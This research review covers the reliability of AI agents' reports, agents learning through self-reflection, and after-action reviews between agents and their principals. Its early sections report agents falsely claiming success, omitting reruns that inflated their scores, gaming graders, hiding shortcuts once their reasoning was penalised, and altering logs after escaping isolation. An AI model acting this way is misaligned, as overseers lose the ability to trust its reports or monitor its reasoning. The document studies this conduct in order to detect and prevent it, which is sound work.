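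Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one gets a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or built on earlier work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups misled by omission, like the shop agent's incomplete summary, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result.

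*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the experiments inspected. But according to the paper, most such evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and no known study has checked these verdicts claim by claim against blinded human judgements.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the records. A principal with little time could therefore focus on checking claims of success.

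Some newer models do better. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and judged for themselves whether they had completed each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 70% of its failures, compared with 36.8% and 29.3% for two systems that used Claude Opus. Some of the remaining attempts ended before the agent reported anything, so not all of these failures involved a false claim of success.

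### Why training can reward a good story

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish an agent that ran a test from one that only claims it did.

Suppose the grader gives 10 points for a report of complete success, 4 for an honest report of a gap, and 0 for a false claim of success that it catches. An agent that can't run the refund test scores higher on average by claiming success, unless the grader catches at least 60% of false claims. If an honest report earned 8 points, catching 20% would be enough, but the agent would then gain only 2 points by finishing the job instead of reporting a gap.

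Smyth and colleagues think something like this may explain their results, though they did not test it. They report that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped tedious work it could have done.

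False reports could also arise with a careful grader. If training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, the grader never sees a false claim to punish. The model could learn either to finish its work or to say that it has finished, and the two would differ only on harder tasks.

How graders score cheating can also change how capable a model appears. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating attempts counted as failures, and tasks more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. METR said the cheating made it especially uncertain about the measurement.

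### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers another way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* that an AI monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching cheating than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. This might tempt developers to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the problem.

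In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

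In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Edmondson's hospital study suggests that managers who punish admitted errors may hear of fewer errors without preventing any. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when less of a model's reasoning is visible, developers may detect less dishonesty even though the model is no more honest.

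The comparison also fails because a nurse who hides an error knows about it and decides to keep quiet, expecting to suffer for admitting it. Training can produce silence without any such decision, by making admissions less common if they score poorly. *Why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that the reasoning before a misleading summary often contains no plan to deceive. A typical example is "Let me summarize what I've done." In Epoch AI's test, however, the transcripts showed that both models recognised their reruns would falsely raise their scores.

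A manager can regain a nurse's trust by responding well the next time someone admits a mistake, but reassuring a model would not undo its training. Developers have to change what the training rewards.

### Training a model to confess

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method OpenAI has tried for rewarding a model when it admits what it did wrong. The model does a task and then writes a "confession" of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step to 25% of GPT-5's training in the experiment.

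A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the score for the task. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets a model turn itself in and still keep the reward it earned by misbehaving. The Army likewise keeps admissions in a review out of soldiers' evaluations, but soldiers have to trust their commanders to do so, whereas developers can build the separation into the scoring used in training.

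If the shop agent had falsely claimed that the refund test passed, it would keep its 10 points and could earn more by confessing. Because the false claim would not lower its score, confession training does not by itself discourage misbehaviour, though the newsletter concludes that it can help to detect it. The grader also needs some way to check what the model did, or a plausible but false confession could score as well as a true one. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept.

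### Checking the report against the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the earlier records. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given the same material and asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Telling the model what kinds of misstatement to look for evidently helped.

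The researchers also decided which claims were unfaithful, so the detector may have scored well partly because it applied their own ideas. The Navy's research on mental models had the same problem. One of the detector's mistakes came from being too strict. It flagged an agent's report that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterward. The installation normally creates that file.

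These checks would save users some trouble. When users challenged a false claim, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

A log is useful as ground truth only if it is accurate. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 40 pairs of tool outputs in which only one version included an important disclosure. Agents overclaimed much less when they saw the disclosure. AI verifiers that had judged a claim without it usually reversed their verdict when they saw the version that included it. For example, if a search tool stops at 20 documents without saying so, an agent may report that an archive holds only 20, and a verifier with the same log will agree.

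Agents may even tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's account of an incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some expected a grader to inspect their logs and tested ways to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions. An organisation that relies on logs therefore needs to keep them where the agent can't change them.

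Checking the result instead of the log would miss rule-breaking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which agents had broken the task's rules to reach the right result in 27% to 78% of the successes they reported. The paper recommends several checks on each attempt, including independently regrading the agent's claim and examining how it did the work.

### Requiring agents to state failures and doubts

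Some false reports begin when a tool returns nothing useful and the agent makes up a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often agents stated values that their tools had not returned. The rate was 14.1% when the prompt told agents to defer to their tools, and 4.5% when it told them to verify the output instead.

The tools' responses made an even bigger difference. Agents with the original prompt invented a value 45.3% of the time when a tool reported success but withheld the data for lack of permission, and never when it reported a server error or a timeout. Developers can therefore prevent some false reports by making tools report failures explicitly.

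*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes this approach in Earth science, where agents had responded to failed downloads by substituting random numbers for climate data. The developers now require a tool that can't reach its source to return an explicit error that names what is missing. A separate check stops the work if it finds random numbers in place of data. That rule has stopped at least one case, but the paper gives no rates from before and after the change.

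Agents can also state how uncertain they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in his newsletter in which an agent must estimate the properties of an unknown material and give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The agent can use a simulator, which may leave out some of the real physics. When it did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. An agent's ranges may be inaccurate, but researchers who know the true values can use them to measure how often the agent is overconfident.

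Asking an agent to account for its work is not enough. Smyth and colleagues asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, and most of those that skipped files still gave a misleading account. A more specific question may work better because a program can check the answer. The shop owner could require the agent to list every requested step that it changed, skipped or failed to complete. If the agent skipped the refund test, a summary that left it out would only be incomplete, but a list that left it out would be false, and a program could detect this by checking the log.

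## Can AI agents learn by reflecting on their own work?

AI agents can improve by reviewing their own work, mainly when something outside the model shows whether they succeeded. A model that reconsiders its answer without such feedback sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Saving written lessons for later tasks has raised agents' scores on several tests, but bad lessons can leave an agent worse off than having none. An agent can do all this without whoever assigned the task learning how it understood the instructions.

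### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described a way for agents to learn from failure without retraining the model. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a function that takes 10% off orders over £50. The loop might run like this:

1. The agent writes the function and a few tests. One test expects an £80 order to cost £72.
2. The agent runs the tests. The function returns £8, so that test fails.
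3. The agent looks at the code and the failed test, then writes a lesson: "I returned the discount instead of the discounted price. Subtract the discount from the total."
4. The agent tries again with the lesson in front of it. The function returns £72 and passes every test.

With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a standard problem set, up from 80% without it. On a second set, its score fell from 80% to 77%. The agent wrote its own tests, and 16% of the solutions that passed them on the second set were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

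The researchers also removed parts of the loop to see which mattered, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Written lessons, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, no written lessons | 60% |
| Tests and written lessons | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its code already worked, so it kept editing and broke some of it. Tests alone did not help either, which suggests that putting the cause of a failure into words was useful. But a difference of eight points is only four problems, so chance could explain some of these differences.

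### Second thoughts without new evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to criticise their own answers and try again, with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, partly because being asked to reconsider made it more likely to choose another plausible option.

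Earlier studies had reported gains because researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the method requires already having the answers, which leaves little need for the model.

Models have since become better at catching their own mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. The researchers suggest that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, strengthen an ability that earlier models already had. If so, these models do much of their reflecting before they first answer,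 which leaves fewer mistakes to fix in a later review.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that models gained most from reviewing their answers when the answers were easy to check. On logic puzzles of this kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On a very hard exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

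Revision is also more likely to hurt better models, because they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out that the net effect depends on how often the first answer is right. A model that is right 95% of the time gains two points by fixing 40% of its errors, but spoiling just 2.1% of its correct answers cancels that gain. A model that is right half the time would gain 20 points by fixing the same share, and would have to spoil 40% of its correct answers to lose them. On a set of 1,319 mathematics problems, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of 29 models Zhang examined, fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, but those models would have even fewer errors to fix on tasks like these.

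*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, observes that a model that never learned a fact cannot get it by reviewing its own work. For example, an agent that doesn't know a payment company has changed its refund rules will not discover this by rereading its code.

### Keeping lessons for later tasks

Reflexion's lessons help an agent retry the same task. Later systems save lessons to use on different tasks, much as the Army tries to pass on what one unit has learned.

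In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent builds a "playbook" that it reads before each task. One model does the task, a second draws lessons from the record, and a third turns them into short entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook. ACE avoids having a model rewrite all the notes at once because that can destroy them. In one run of an earlier system, a rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

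In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then writes lessons from both successes and failures.

| | ACE | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of success | Results of running the code; sometimes the correct answer | A model's judgement |
| Form of a lesson | A short entry, with counts of how often it helped or misled | A title, a one-sentence description and advice |
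| Lessons the agent sees | The whole playbook | Those from the most similar tasks |
| Lessons dropped | Near-duplicates | None |
| Example of a gain | 42.4% to 59.5% on tasks in simulated apps | 46.7% to 53.9% on tasks in copies of websites |

The feedback an agent learns from doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be informative. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time on shopping tasks, and the results hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time. When ACE labelled financial documents without the correct answers to learn from, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

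### How stored lessons go wrong

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents build ACE playbooks several times from the same tasks in different orders. In one setting, agents scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three different ones. Across all settings, the worst playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points.

One harmful rule required the agent to give an answer whenever it finished a task, though many tasks called only for an action. With rules like this in its instructions, the agent gave an unwanted answer in 69.0% of those action-only tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. Yet the model reviewing the work marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It saw only attempts in which the agent had the rule, so it could not compare them with attempts without it. The telecom company that kept adding checks to its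 projects lacked the same kind of comparison.

Pham and colleagues use a small experiment to decide which of a playbook's lessons to keep. They sort the lessons into eight groups, include or leave out each group at random on practice tasks, and keep the groups that raise the success rate. They also build several playbooks and choose whichever works best in practice, or none. The average success rate was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the whole playbook and 54.1 without one. Letting the agent pick the lessons gave 53.8, no better than having no playbook. These results all come from fairly small open models, and stronger ones might write better lessons.

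Stronger models still make mistakes when they explain a failure. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol drew from failed attempts when it wasn't told that the attempts had failed. Depending on the type of task, 25% to 39% of its updates blamed the wrong cause. Agents also made sound advice too general, for example by turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page".

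The same study found that lessons from failures often helped an agent redo the failed task but rarely helped with new ones. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, in four of five settings agents with those lessons did no better on new tasks than agents with none. Lessons from successes transferred better. Ellis and Davidi found that soldiers learned at least as fast when their reviews covered successes as well as failures, which is a similar reason not to review only what went wrong.

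Repeated rewriting can also make lessons less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents kept their own notes while solving a long series of visual puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% with no notes, rose to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. The researchers recommend keeping the original records as well as the lessons.

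Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Learn2Play Bench*, using new games whose rules agents had to discover. Agents running on Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 points when they reread complete records of earlier games, 40.4 with Reflexion and 31.9 with no memory. With Claude Opus 5, Reflexion and complete records scored about the same (48.8 and 48.2). Complete records are long, but an agent can return to them when a lesson proves wrong. In one game, an agent that had failed to combine two ingredients wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

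A sensible precaution is to treat each lesson as a guess. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson before storing it, on tasks like the one it came from and on cases where it might not apply. Similarly, the Army's opposing force doesn't count a lesson as learned until soldiers have tried it in another battle.

### Is self-reflection a debrief?

Self-reflection meets three of the four conditions that researchers set for a debrief. The agent works out the lessons itself, the purpose is to improve, and the lessons come from a specific attempt. But a model that only rereads its own answer doesn't meet the fourth condition, which is to use more than one source of information.

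Test results partly fix this because they give the agent information it did not already have. A human reviewer can do the same, but a second model may not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that another model's criticism is outside evidence only if that model can observe something independently, for example by running the code.

Adding copies of the same model helps less than adding independent judges, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training, and an average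 of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, two such versions are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and two different models are worth about 1.6, which is better but still well short of two.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different viewpoint.

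Discussion between copies does not add much either. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model debate mathematics problems over two rounds, the copies got 83.0% of them right. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, which needs the same number of responses, gave 88.2%.

All these judges and reviewers saw much the same material. The tank company's crews, by contrast, learned from one another because they had been in different places and seen different things. Copies of one model that had worked on different parts of a project could likewise give one another new facts, but they would probably still read an ambiguous instruction the same way.

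### What the principal does not learn

The shop owner asked for a discount on orders "over £50". Suppose the agent assumes that an order of exactly £50 does not qualify, and writes a test to match. The function passes, so the loop ends and the agent learns nothing. If the owner meant £50 or more, both the code and the test are wrong. More rounds of reflection would not reveal the mistake, and a copy of the agent would probably write the same test.

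Even if the agent received a customer's complaint and corrected the function, the owner might never learn that the request was unclear, and could word the next one the same way. In an after-action review, the commander hears what subordinates thought the order meant. Reflexion, ACE and ReasoningBank have no such step, and the researchers measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether anyone understood them better.

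The written lessons could still help a principal who reads them. Shinn and colleagues suggest that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool. ACE's entries are in plain language, so an expert can find and delete a wrong one. A person who opened the playbook in Pham and colleagues' study could have seen the agent's rule that every task needed an answer, but the counts beside it would have shown 123 votes for it and none against.

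## What review between AI agents and their principals could do the same job?

After a task, a principal should know how the agent interpreted the instructions, and the agent should interpret the next ones better. A review could achieve this if the agent states its understanding of the job before it starts, the principal compares that statement with a log of what the agent did, and they check any lesson on a later task. Researchers have tested parts of this process with people, mainly by studying tools that help someone see what an agent did. No published study appears to have tested the whole process.

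*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that researchers had concentrated on how teams assign roles and coordinate, with much less attention to how teams improve over time.

### Who or what can learn

The soldiers in an after-action review will usually fight the next battle too, so they take the lessons with them. The model that runs an agent normally doesn't change between tasks, so even if the agent agrees with a principal's correction, the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

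A lesson can change the principal, the instructions stored for the agent, or the model itself if its developer retrains it. In the discount example, the shop owner asked for 10% off orders "over £50" but meant £50 or more.

| What changes | Possible lesson | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | The owner writes "£50 or more" next time | Everyone who works for the owner, human or AI |
| The stored instructions | A note states that the shop's price limits include the amount named | Any agent that loads the note |
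| The model | The developer trains it to ask about borderline amounts | All the developer's customers, but not until the next version |

If only the note changes, the misunderstanding will return when the owner uses an agent without the note. If the owner changes how they give instructions but the note stays the same, a colleague who gives the agent an instruction similar to the original will have the same trouble.

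Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that giving people and agents the same records does not by itself give them a shared understanding. They say an agent "understands" something only in the sense that it keeps certain records and acts in certain ways. A principal can judge an agent's understanding by whether it acts as intended when something unexpected happens.

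Some developers already store lessons for their agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. One described the file of standing instructions as the "most important asset" and was constantly improving it. Most of the others relied on the prompt for each task. They rarely watched an agent at work, and talked most about reviewing its output afterward. These reviews were mainly for finding and fixing mistakes in the code, so a developer could finish one without asking how the agent had interpreted the request.

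### Reviewing a run as a workflow

A log of an agent's run can be too long and detailed for most people to follow. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the log into a diagram after the agent has finished. Each box is a step, such as reading a file or sorting reviews, and the lines show where the data went. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or rerun that step.

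The researchers tested the tool on 20 people who used agents at least weekly. Participants read a description of an office task, watched a replay of an agent doing it, and judged whether it had succeeded. In some sessions they had only a chat window with the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the result. In others they also had the diagram. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78% without it.

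Every run contained an error. In two of the four tasks the error was in the prompt, and the agent had done what it was told.

| Error | Where it lay | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a made-up place on a CV as European | Agent | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Adding old customer reviews along with the new ones | Agent | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Sending two groups of news articles to each other's destinations | Prompt | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
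| Leaving out a separate list of non-fiction books | Prompt | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. One participant noticed that the diagram had branches for two lists of books when it should have had three. It helped little with the made-up place, because nothing in the sequence of steps was wrong.

Across the two prompt errors, people judged correctly in 10 of 11 sessions with the diagram and 5 of 12 without it. This is encouraging because a principal needs to notice bad instructions as well as bad work. But the participants had not written these prompts, and they had a separate description of what the task required. A principal who checks a result against their own prompt may repeat the mistake they made when writing it.

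The study also could not measure false alarms, because all 23 runs were failures. Someone who called every run a failure would have had a perfect score, so the diagram might have helped partly by making people more suspicious. A fairer test would include runs in which nothing went wrong.

How people used the evidence seems to matter as much as having it. Those who looked only at the agent's output were right in one of ten sessions, and those who looked only at the diagram were wrong in both of theirs. People who compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who missed an error likened the result to a bank statement, whose summary people trust without checking each entry.

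Participants then did a related task, such as screening the same job candidates for a different post. They could either edit the diagram and run it again or write a new prompt with the old one in front of them. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Editing the diagram took slightly longer on average (6 minutes 12 seconds against 5 minutes 24 seconds). Nine people preferred to edit the diagram, six preferred the prompt, and five said it depended on the task, preferring the diagram for small changes.

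This experiment tested whether people could reuse a procedure. Those who edited the diagram did not have to instruct the agent again, so the result doesn't show whether reviewing a run helps people write clearer instructions.

### After-Action Review for AI

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Army's method into a seven-step review for people deciding when to rely on an AI system. The researchers tried it on an AI that played a strategy game. A facilitator first explains the rules and the AI's objective. For each decision, the reviewer predicts what should happen, describes what did, explains why, and suggests what the AI should do differently. At the end, the reviewer draws conclusions about the AI as a whole. The AI neither takes part nor changes, so only the reviewer learns.

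In two small studies, with 11 and 22 participants, people said the questions helped them organise their thoughts. But several were sure the AI was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular enemy base, when it looked only two moves ahead. People reviewing a modern agent's log could easily make the same mistake, because any sequence of actions that ends in success can look planned.

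Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). Everyone saw the same diagrams of the AI's predictions, which contained ten faults, some of them exaggerated to make them easier to notice. The group that followed the review process found 23% of the faults on average, against 8% for the other group. The review group also reported about twice as many problems, and a larger share of its reports were right (18% against 12%).

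People in the review group also spent longer on the task, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one part of a diagram before starting another. Any of these might have helped as much as the questions. Both groups had the same explanations, so the experiment is still good evidence that people need a procedure as well as an explanation. Nobody had given the AI instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about those.

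### Replaying work with a machine teammate

Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, describe a tool for reviewing a session in which a person and an AI build a house together in the video game Minecraft. It plays back what each of them saw, side by side, and marks the moments when the AI made a decision. The person can also type questions, such as why the AI kept chopping wood when they already had enough for the whole house.

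The language model GPT-4 writes the answers, using a log of events and a written description of how the AI works. GPT-4 is separate from the AI that chopped the wood, so its answers are interpretations of the log. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not always accurate.

They had not yet tested the tool on people, but they proposed an experiment in which each person would build three houses with the AI, with or without a review after each. The researchers would introduce faults into the AI's perception, decisions or actions, which are much the same categories that fighter pilots use for their own errors. The experiment would test whether people could tell why the AI was behaving oddly.

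Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested their tool on 66 people who supervised two self-driving vehicles in a simulator. Between two missions, each person reviewed four moments from the first. One group saw a replay with coloured outlines showing when a vehicle was driving itself, slowing down or stopped. Another watched a plain screen recording, and a third heard a spoken account.

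All three groups did better on the second mission, by 16% to 24%, with no significant difference between them. No group went without a review, so practice alone might explain the gain. Among the 28 people who had been least aware of what the vehicles were doing, awareness rose by 72% with the coloured replay, 42% with the spoken account and 22% with the recording, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The experimenter told everyone what they should have done, so the sessions were closer to a critique than to an after-action review.

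### One task from order to lesson

These tools can help a principal find out what an agent did, but the principal also needs to learn how the agent interpreted the order. Suppose a supplier recalls a kettle, and the shop owner asks an agent to deal with it. A full review might run like this:

1. **The owner states the intent.** The task is to email everyone who has bought the kettle since March and offer a refund. The purpose is to handle the recall, and the end state is that every buyer has the offer.
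2. **The agent briefs back.** Before doing anything, it writes that it will find the orders, email each buyer and report how many emails it sent. The owner approves.
3. **The agent does the work, and separate software logs it.** The agent finds 412 orders. Of its emails, 389 arrive and 23 fail, and it reports both numbers accurately.
4. **They review the run.** The owner is alarmed that 23 people have had no warning, and asks what the agent took the emails to be for. It answers that they were to give buyers a refund, which matches its brief-back. The owner now realises that the order never mentioned that the kettle can catch fire. The log shows that the shop had mobile numbers for 19 of the 23. It also shows that 31 kettles went to an address other than the buyer's, probably as gifts.
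5. **The owner stores a lesson.** A new note tells agents that in a safety recall the aim is to reach whoever has the product. If an email fails, the agent should send a text message, and it should tell the owner the same day about anyone it can't reach.
6. **They check the lesson on the next task.** A month later, a supplier recalls a phone charger. Some customers bought it through a marketplace that hides their email addresses. The owner writes down what the agent ought to do about them, then compares this with the agent's brief-back.

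The brief-back matters because, as in the Army, it records an understanding before anyone knows the result, whereas a later explanation may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its reasons roughly 10% of the time, and so confident that the mistake was hard to spot. Another found that agents rarely got back on track after a mid-task correction and usually had to stop and start again, which is another reason to ask for a brief-back.

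But Shattuck's experiment showed that a good brief-back is not enough when the situation changes, so the owner should also ask the agent what it would do if something went wrong. Asking "What will you do if you can't reach someone?" would probably have revealed the problem before the agent sent any emails.

Unlike commanders, principals can also run the same operation again under a different order. The owner could give a fresh copy of the agent the original order plus one sentence, "These kettles can catch fire, and we want nobody to use one", and ask only for a plan. If the agent now plans to send text messages and to ask buyers to warn anyone they gave a kettle to, it probably left out those steps the first time because the order didn't state its purpose. An agent may produce different plans from the same order, so the owner should try each version several times.

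The owner can test the note the same way, by asking for plans with and without it. If a clear statement of purpose alone is enough, the shop doesn't need the note. The owner should also try the note on a task it shouldn't affect, such as sending a newsletter. A careless version of the lesson, "If an email fails, send a text message", would lead the agent to text people about a sale.

The comparison in the last step also gives the owner a rough measure of shared understanding. If the owner predicts the agent's actions no better after ten reviews than after one, the reviews are not working.

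### Choosing which runs to review

Reviewing 200 agent tasks a week at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours. Software could pick out the runs that matter most, such as those in which the agent departed from its brief-back or took an irreversible action. Lindley and colleagues similarly recommend identifying "consequential moments" when people and agents may need to rebuild their understanding. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended After-Action Review for AI with visual tools for analysing agents in more complex environments.

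The owner should also review some runs at random. Reviewing only runs that ended badly, as some hospital conferences do with their cases, would miss misunderstandings that happened to cause no harm. Suppose the agent misinterprets 5% of its tasks. Ten random reviews a week would take the owner about 100 minutes and have a 40% chance of including at least one misinterpreted task. Over four weeks, the chance would be 87%.

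Brief-backs take time too. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, while waiting until the end lets errors build up. An owner might ask for a brief-back only when the task is new or a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Keeping the lessons useful

Agents normally start each task afresh, so their stored notes have to be good. More notes are not always better. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents files of background information raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success. Agents' own playbooks can also contain harmful rules. Adding a check for every problem slowed projects at one telecom company.

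Notes can also stay on file after the reasons for them have gone. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge as the work changes, and have to rebuild it. If the shop stopped collecting mobile numbers, its recall note would still tell agents to look for them. The owner could give each note a date, a link to the review it came from and a person responsible for it, then delete any that no longer change what the agent does. A new version of the model may interpret the same note differently, so the owner should repeat the checks after an upgrade.

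Lindley and colleagues also cite evidence that people give AI models little feedback, much of it poor. A review that ends with a long form will probably not last, as the public agency found when it sent questionnaires to its project leaders. The owner may do better to decide only one thing at each review, whether to change the next order, the notes or nothing.

### Examining the principal's own mistakes

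In the kettle example, the agent did what it had agreed to, and the owner made the mistake. A less honest owner could have blamed the agent for not using its initiative and added a rule. The principal usually runs the review, chooses the evidence and decides what counts as an error. The Army prefers outside facilitators partly to avoid this.

The agent may not help much in finding misunderstandings. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did less than people to make sure both sides understood each other, for example by asking for clarification, and seemed to assume that they did. An agent that simply agrees with the owner's account will leave the owner's mistake uncorrected.

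One remedy is to ask a colleague who knows nothing about the run to read the original order and say what it requires. If the colleague, like the agent, thinks the job is to offer refunds, the order was unclear. A second copy of the agent would be a less useful judge, but the owner could use it to find wordings that model tends to misinterpret.

### When reviews become training data

Gu and colleagues suggest using the transcript of a review to update the agent. Developers could learn from reviews, which contain real instructions that agents misinterpreted, and spare thousands of principals from correcting the same mistake.

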